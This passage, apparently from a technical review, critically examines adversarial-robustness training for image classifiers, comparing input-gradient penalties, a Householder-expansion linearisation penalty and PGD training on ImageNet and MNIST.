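This is strong evidence about the mechanism, but Dauphin and colleagues penalised weight gradients and measured clean accuracy. Repeating their swap with an input-gradient penalty and evaluating with AutoAttack would show whether the result also holds for adversarial robustness.

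The ResNet-50 results suggest that it does. A ReLU network could fail in two ways. It could have a small gradient at the clean images but still have kinks nearby, which should give good clean accuracy and poor robustness. Or training could fail to reduce the penalty without destroying the classifier. The ReLU network's clean accuracy was 16.94%, so the second happened.

ReLU doesn't always fail with double backpropagation, though. CURE also uses double backpropagation, and it made ReLU networks moderately robust on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested ReLU with only one penalty strength and one recipe, so a weaker penalty or a slower schedule might have done better than 6.82%.

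Smooth activations are not all equally good. As Dauphin and colleagues made GELU sharper, and so closer to ReLU, the networks trained with the penalty became less accurate, while ordinary training was unaffected. A very sharp activation has a large second derivative over only a narrow range, so few inputs contribute to the update and the estimate is noisy.

This may conflict with what suits adversarial training. Yu and colleagues got their best adversarial training results with peak second derivatives between 4 and 10, and GELU's peak is only 0.8. Softplus is as smooth as GELU and worked in the LLR networks, but in one of Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments on vision transformers, attributions became more robust only with GELU. They don't explain the difference.

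### Computation compared with PGD-3 and single-step training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count 5 passes per update for the penalty and 8 for PGD-3, and their timings closely match these counts. They didn't time single-step or two-step training, so the estimates below assume that each attack step takes as long as one step of PGD-3.

| Swin-B training | Passes per update | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
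| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 |
| Single-step | 4 | 1.48 (estimate) |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 |
| PGD-2 | 6 | 2.21 (estimate) |
| PGD-3 | 8 | 2.94 |

Training with the gradient penalty takes 63% as long as training with PGD-3, a modest saving. It takes about 25% longer than single-step training, so it is preferable only if it is more accurate or more stable.

There is some evidence for both. The team trained a Swin-B with FGSM and a random start on the same 100-epoch schedule. It collapsed after epoch 43, and by epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under PGD-100. Just before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust under PGD-10 than the penalised network, which never collapsed.

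The 0.8-point advantage is small, and FGSM with a random start is more fragile than some later single-step methods. N-FGSM and ELLE-A prevent collapse at moderate budgets on CIFAR-10. Either would be a stronger baseline, as would a short schedule that ends before the collapse. In the GradAlign experiments, which used a different network and schedule, training on ImageNet did not collapse at budgets up to 6/255. PGD-2 is also missing, although it would take only about a fifth longer than the penalty and might close much of the 4.5-point gap.

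Single-step training also becomes more stable when the starting weights are already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, adapted an adversarially trained Swin-B to other image datasets. FGSM did not collapse at 4/255 or 8/255, where it was on average 0.39 and 1.39 points less robust than PGD-7, and it took a quarter of the time. Adding GradAlign's penalty took 51% longer than plain FGSM and did not improve average robustness. This approach needs a network that is already robust, whereas the gradient penalty worked from ordinary weights. But for adapting an existing robust model, single-step training looks like the better choice.

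Jacobian penalties take more computation with smooth activations. Etmann shows that locally linear activations such as ReLU cut the calculations for a Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian by about a third, because the terms containing the activation's second derivative are zero. The GELU results suggest that these terms are worth computing.

### Gradients on misclassified images

The penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B have similar gradients on average, but not on the clean images they misclassify. In the adversarially trained network, nearly all of these images have large gradients, so the distribution of gradient sizes over all images has two peaks. In the penalised network, many misclassified images have small gradients, and the second peak is missing.

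The formula g = Jᵀ(π − y) makes the first pattern unsurprising. When the model is confidently wrong, π − y is large, so the gradient can be small only if the Jacobian is small in the relevant direction. The penalty encourages this on every training image, whether or not the model classifies it correctly. But a misclassified image already counts as an error in robust accuracy, and flattening the loss around it can't change that. Some of the penalty's effect may therefore be wasted on these images. Nobody seems to have tested whether weighting the penalty towards correctly classified images would help.

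The adversarially trained network also has more gradient entries very close to zero, almost all of them in the green channel. Doubling the penalty on green did not reproduce the benefit and lowered both clean and robust accuracy by about 0.3 points.

### Aligning gradients with edges

Input gradients in robust networks look like the image, with the largest values along object edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by correlating the log of each pixel's gradient with the log of its edge strength. The average correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B and 0.56 for both robust ones.

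They then trained a network for this property alone. At each step, they drew a class at random, favouring the likely ones, and computed the gradient of its logit with respect to the image. The training loss rewarded a high cosine similarity between that gradient and a map of the image's edges. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, so the objective did not encourage small gradients. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieves.

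They conclude that the gradients' resemblance to the image causes robustness, but another of their experiments makes that doubtful. When they aligned the saliency map, which keeps only the absolute size of each pixel's gradient, the gradients again followed the edges but flipped sign from one pixel to the next, and the network was not robust.

The successful version instead aligns the gradients with an edge map, which has no negative values and is the same for every class. If the alignment were perfect, the gradients of all the logits would be multiples of one map, and an attacker could change the gap between two logits, to first order, only by moving the image along that map. This would remove most harmful directions whatever the map showed. Training with another smooth map, unrelated to edges, would test whether the robustness comes from the edges or from using the same map for every class.

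### Extensions and other data

No one seems to have independently replicated the Swin-B result on ImageNet or tried the penalty on larger models, such as Swin-L, where adversarial training reaches 59.56%. Adversarial training with three steps remains common. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four robust ImageNet classifiers, including a Swin-L, all trained with PGD-3 at 4/255.

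Later work has mostly changed which part of the gradient to penalise. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias*, a 2025 workshop paper, penalises only the high-frequency part, the rapid changes from one pixel to the next. On CIFAR-10, this penalty more than doubled a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the paper did not test against AutoAttack.

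*DeepDefense* (2025) aligns the gradient with the input at every layer, so small changes at right angles to the input have no first-order effect on the loss. But an ℓ∞ attacker can also change the input in other directions. If the gradient is parallel to an image whose values are all of similar size, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is close to the largest possible for its Euclidean length, so that length still has to be small to limit the attack's effect.

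*ChainzRule* (2026) applies a derivative penalty to tabular and language data as well as images. It avoids double backpropagation by carrying the input derivatives forward through the network layer by layer. The extra computation grows with the number of inputs, which is acceptable for a table with twenty columns. Double backpropagation takes far less computation for data the size of an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 colour values at 224 by 224 pixels.

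## A linearisation penalty without input derivatives

Double backpropagation is necessary only because the penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim avoid that derivative by computing a set of sensitive directions from the hidden layers of a ReLU network during the forward pass, so training needs only the usual backward pass to the weights. ELLE's penalty and DREG also avoid input derivatives, so Johnson and Rim slightly overstate the case when they describe every earlier method that drops the search for adversarial examples as relying on them. However, ELLE worked poorly without an FGSM attack, and DREG has no results against attacks.

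### A ReLU layer as a change of rank one

The directions come from the low-rank Householder expansion, which Rim, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks*, developed to study a network that forecasts tsunamis. Let z hold the values that enter the ReLUs of one layer. Their output is the average of z and |z|. These two vectors have the same length, which means that a reflection turns one into the other. A Householder reflection has the form I − 2vvᵀ, where v here is the unit vector along |z| − z. Substituting it gives

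$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12\big(z+|z|\big)=(I-vv^\top)\,z.$$

At this z, the layer acts like the identity plus a rank-one matrix. The vector v has nonzero entries only for units that are switched off.

For a network with L weight matrices and no offsets, the logits are then

$$f(x)=W_L\,(I-v_{L-1}v_{L-1}^\top)\,W_{L-1}\cdots(I-v_1v_1^\top)\,W_1\,x.$$

Multiplying this out gives 2^(L−1) terms. One of them, F₀ = W_L⋯W₁, is the network with its ReLUs removed, and is the same for every input. Each of the others contains at least one vvᵀ and so has rank one. Its output direction depends only on the v furthest to the left, and its input direction only on the v furthest to the right. With L − 1 hidden layers, there are at most L − 1 directions of each kind, however many terms there are:

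$$\phi_\ell=W_L\cdots W_{\ell+1}\big(\sigma(z_\ell)-z_\ell\big),\qquad \psi_\ell=W_1^\top\cdots W_\ell^\top\big(\sigma(z_\ell)-z_\ell\big).$$

The algorithm gets the output direction φ_ℓ by taking the difference that the ReLUs made at layer ℓ and passing it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. It gets the input direction ψ_ℓ by passing the same difference back through the transposed weights.

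### A two-layer example

Take the familiar input x = (0.6, 0.4) and a network with three hidden units:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\1&-3\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden values are z = (1, −0.6, −0.8), so the second and third units are off and the logits are (2, 1). The ReLUs change z by (0, 0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1 and so equals v. The output direction is φ = (0.6, 0.8) and the input direction is ψ = (−1, −1). Without the ReLUs, the logits would be F₀x = (1.4, 0.2), and adding φ recovers the actual logits, (2, 1).

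The expansion reproduces the logits at x exactly, but it doesn't give the right slope there. Holding v fixed gives the first matrix below, while the network's true Jacobian is the second:

$$F_0+F_\sigma=\begin{pmatrix}7.6&-6.4\\1.8&-0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}6&-4\\3&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices map x to (2, 1). At (0.5, 0.5), where the same units are active as at x, the network's logits are (1, 0.5). The first matrix gives (0.6, 0.8) there, which predicts the wrong class.

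The true Jacobian removes both inactive units, which is a rank-two change, while the Householder version removes only the combination of them that occurs at x. The two are equal when each layer has a single inactive unit, but with more they generally differ, even for arbitrarily small changes to the input. Rim and colleagues call the frozen map first-order accurate, though they note that it doesn't preserve the zeros of the ReLU. The expansion therefore has low rank because it matches the network's value at one point, and we can infer little from this about the network's derivatives.

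In a network with one hidden layer, the input direction ψ combines the weights of the inactive units, which don't affect the logits nearby. Moving along ψ brings those units, on a weighted average, closer to switching on. So ψ points towards places where the network's slope may change, rather than in the direction that currently changes the logits fastest. In the example, a step along (−1, −1) lowers the margin only a fifth as fast as the steepest step of the same length.

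Input derivatives can be computed without either this approximation or backpropagation to the input. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, freeze the on/off pattern of the units and run a forward pass with one input value set to 1 and the rest to 0. Subtracting the result for an all-zero input gives the exact derivative of every unit with respect to that value. Doing this for all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit is slow, but training with their own penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training when they used three randomly chosen pixels per update.

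### From the worst-case loss to the trained penalty

Johnson and Rim add the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x)+\gamma\,\phi_\ell,\ \text{the model's own prediction at }x\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, and γ is a random number between −1 and 1, redrawn at each update. λ is adjusted to keep the penalty at one hundredth of the ordinary loss. In the example, with class 1 as the target, the cross-entropy is 0.313 without a shift, 0.371 at γ = 1 and 0.263 at γ = −1.

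Several approximations separate this from the worst-case loss within the budget:

1. A few directions replace the search over all changes. The derivation starts from the singular vectors of F_σ, the input-dependent part of the expansion, and adds up the losses along them instead of taking the largest.
2. The model's own prediction replaces the correct label. The directions don't depend on the label either, so they can't take account of which decision boundary is closest.
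3. The frozen linear map replaces the network's response to a change in the input.
4. F₀ drops out, on the assumption that F_σ dominates it.
5. The vectors φ_ℓ replace the singular vectors and their singular values, which would take too long to compute. They span the same space of outputs (apart from the effect of the offsets), but they are different vectors with different lengths.
6. The random γ replaces the budget ε, which no longer appears anywhere in the penalty.

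The fifth step changes what the penalty measures. Without offsets, the logits are exactly F₀x plus the sum of all the φ_ℓ, so each φ_ℓ is the part of the logits that one layer's ReLUs contribute at x. Penalising φ_ℓ discourages predictions that depend heavily on any one layer's ReLUs. If every φ_ℓ were zero, the network would be a linear classifier, and the penalty would not stop it from being steep. The penalty may still be useful, but it is a heuristic, and any evidence that it improves robustness has to come from experiments.

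This penalty has one advantage over penalties on the loss gradient. Multiplying all the logits by ten also multiplies φ_ℓ by ten, so if the shift changes the predicted class, greater confidence makes the penalty larger.

### Do adversarial examples lie along these directions?

The experiments use a small convolutional network on MNIST with 99.48% clean accuracy. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, doesn't fit the expansion directly, so Johnson and Rim rewrite it with ReLUs using max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). This turns each of the two pooling layers into two ReLU layers. With the three original ReLU layers, the network has seven, which give seven input directions in a 784-dimensional space.

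Each attack budget is a fraction of the image's Euclidean length, which averages about 9.2. At a relative budget of 0.1, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Removing the part of each adversarial change that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace cut this to 9.20%, while removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace cut it only to 25.42%.

The subspace clearly contains much of what makes these changes harmful. But a random subspace is a weak comparison, because it contains on average less than 1% of a change's squared length, and directions built from the network's own weights should overlap more than that with an attack on the network. Comparing them with the Jacobian would be more informative. For ten classes, the differences between the Jacobian's rows span at most nine dimensions, and removing those would eliminate the first-order effect of any attack.

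Removing part of an input change also makes it smaller, which weakens its effect whatever its direction. The earlier tsunami study corrected for this by rescaling. An attack that changed the input by 0.5% changed the forecast by 36%, and its component within the subspace, rescaled to the same size, changed the forecast by 34%. The component outside the subspace had far less effect when rescaled, though Rim and colleagues report the figure as 3% in one place and 8% in another. Rescaling makes the test better, but they show it for only one example.

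The directions are weak attacks. Johnson and Rim moved each image along each ψ_ℓ, both ways, by up to three times the budget of 0.1. This fooled the network at a rate of 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Within the budget, the rate was at most 1.1%, while AutoAttack's was 28.01%. The most harmful changes apparently combine several of these directions with each other or with different ones.

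The trained penalty uses only the output directions φ_ℓ, so none of these experiments tests it directly. Seven vectors can also span seven of the ten logit dimensions, so restricting the outputs to them is a much looser condition than restricting the inputs to seven of 784 dimensions.

### Robustness and training time

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The PGD networks trained with a relative budget of 0.075.

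| Relative ℓ2 budget | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.1 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

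Johnson and Rim conclude that the penalty matches 3-step training up to a budget of 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012. This is weak evidence for the penalty, because there is almost nothing to defend against at such small budgets. At 0.012, the ordinary network is only six images out of 10,000 behind PGD-40, and the penalised network is four ahead. At 0.014, the penalised network is one image behind PGD-40.

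The results at larger budgets are better evidence that the penalty works. At a budget of 0.1, the penalty raises accuracy by 17 points over ordinary training, and PGD-40 raises it by 22. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this gain, because at 0.075 AutoAttack lowered the penalised network's accuracy to 94.94%, while adversarial examples transferred from a second penalised network lowered it only to 97.28%.

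The penalty does worse against ℓ∞ attacks, which none of the networks were trained on. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it has 70.05% accuracy, compared with 86.47% for PGD-3 and 88.67% for PGD-40. The usual ℓ∞ budget on MNIST is 0.3, well above the largest budget tested.

An epoch took about 5.4 seconds with ordinary training, 12.7 with the penalty and 110.5 with PGD-40. Each PGD step adds about 2.65 seconds, so the penalty adds as much time as 2.8 steps. The penalty is 8.7 times faster than PGD-40, but PGD-3 is nearly as robust as PGD-40 and should take about 13.4 seconds per epoch, 5% more than the penalty. Training with PGD-3 also gives more robustness than the penalty at every ℓ2 budget from 0.025 up, so it looks like the better choice even here. The penalised network was also the best of 25 random starts by validation accuracy, and the time per epoch doesn't include that selection.

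The comparison would be less favourable for deeper networks, because each extra ReLU layer adds another partial forward pass. Johnson and Rim suggest combining these passes into one sweep that adds each layer's correction along the way, but this sweep returns the sum of the φ_ℓ, and the penalty requires each one separately.

### How far the affine region reaches

A ReLU network is affine (linear plus a constant) within each region of the input space where no unit switches on or off. Johnson and Rim attribute the penalty's weaker results at larger budgets to changes that move the input out of the clean image's region, because the expansion no longer describes the network outside that region.

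The distance to the region's edge is easy to calculate. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, divide the absolute value entering each ReLU by the dual norm of that value's input gradient, then take the smallest result over all units. In the two-layer example, the second unit is closest to switching, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.6/√10 = 0.190. The decision boundary of the local affine map is 0.277 away, so no change shorter than 0.190 can alter the prediction. If the decision boundary were closer than the edge, its distance would be the exact size of the smallest successful attack. Johnson and Rim's method gives no such certificate.

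These regions are tiny in realistic networks. Lee and colleagues found a median ℓ2 distance to the edge of 0.0006 for an ordinary four-layer network on MNIST, and a maximum of 0.0091 over 10,000 test images. Relative budgets of 0.012 and 0.02 correspond to distances of about 0.11 and 0.18, roughly 180 and 300 times that median. Johnson and Rim used a different network, but it has more than 75,000 ReLU units even before the pooling layers are rewritten, so its regions are unlikely to be much larger. Lee and colleagues raised their median to 0.0092 without loss of accuracy by training to enlarge the regions, but that is still far below 0.11.

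Adversarial examples are almost never in the clean image's region either. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that one can be found there only if the region is large enough. In ordinarily trained MNIST networks, Croce and colleagues could prove that the nearest decision boundary lay inside the region for at most 0.02% of test images.

So an attack has probably left the region long before the penalty starts to fall behind PGD training. The results don't suggest a sudden breakdown either. At budgets of 0.05, 0.075, 0.1, 0.125 and 0.15, the penalty achieves between 73% and 79% of PGD-40's gain over ordinary training. At smaller budgets, the gains are too small to show whether this share differs. If leaving the region were the main problem, we would expect the share to drop steadily as the budget grows. The penalty seems moderately effective as a regulariser at all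 these budgets, and its shortfall becomes visible once attacks succeed often enough to measure it.

A linear model can remain useful well outside the region where it is exact. When one unit switches, the network's matrix changes by a rank-one term, which may be small, and the effects of many switches may partly cancel. The model stops being useful at the distance where these changes add up to a substantially different slope. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) prove that an averaged measure of the density of region boundaries near the data gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies there. A network with few boundaries near the data therefore can't vary much there. Johnson and Rim could test their own explanation by measuring how many boundaries an attack crosses at each budget, and how much the Jacobian changes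 along the way.
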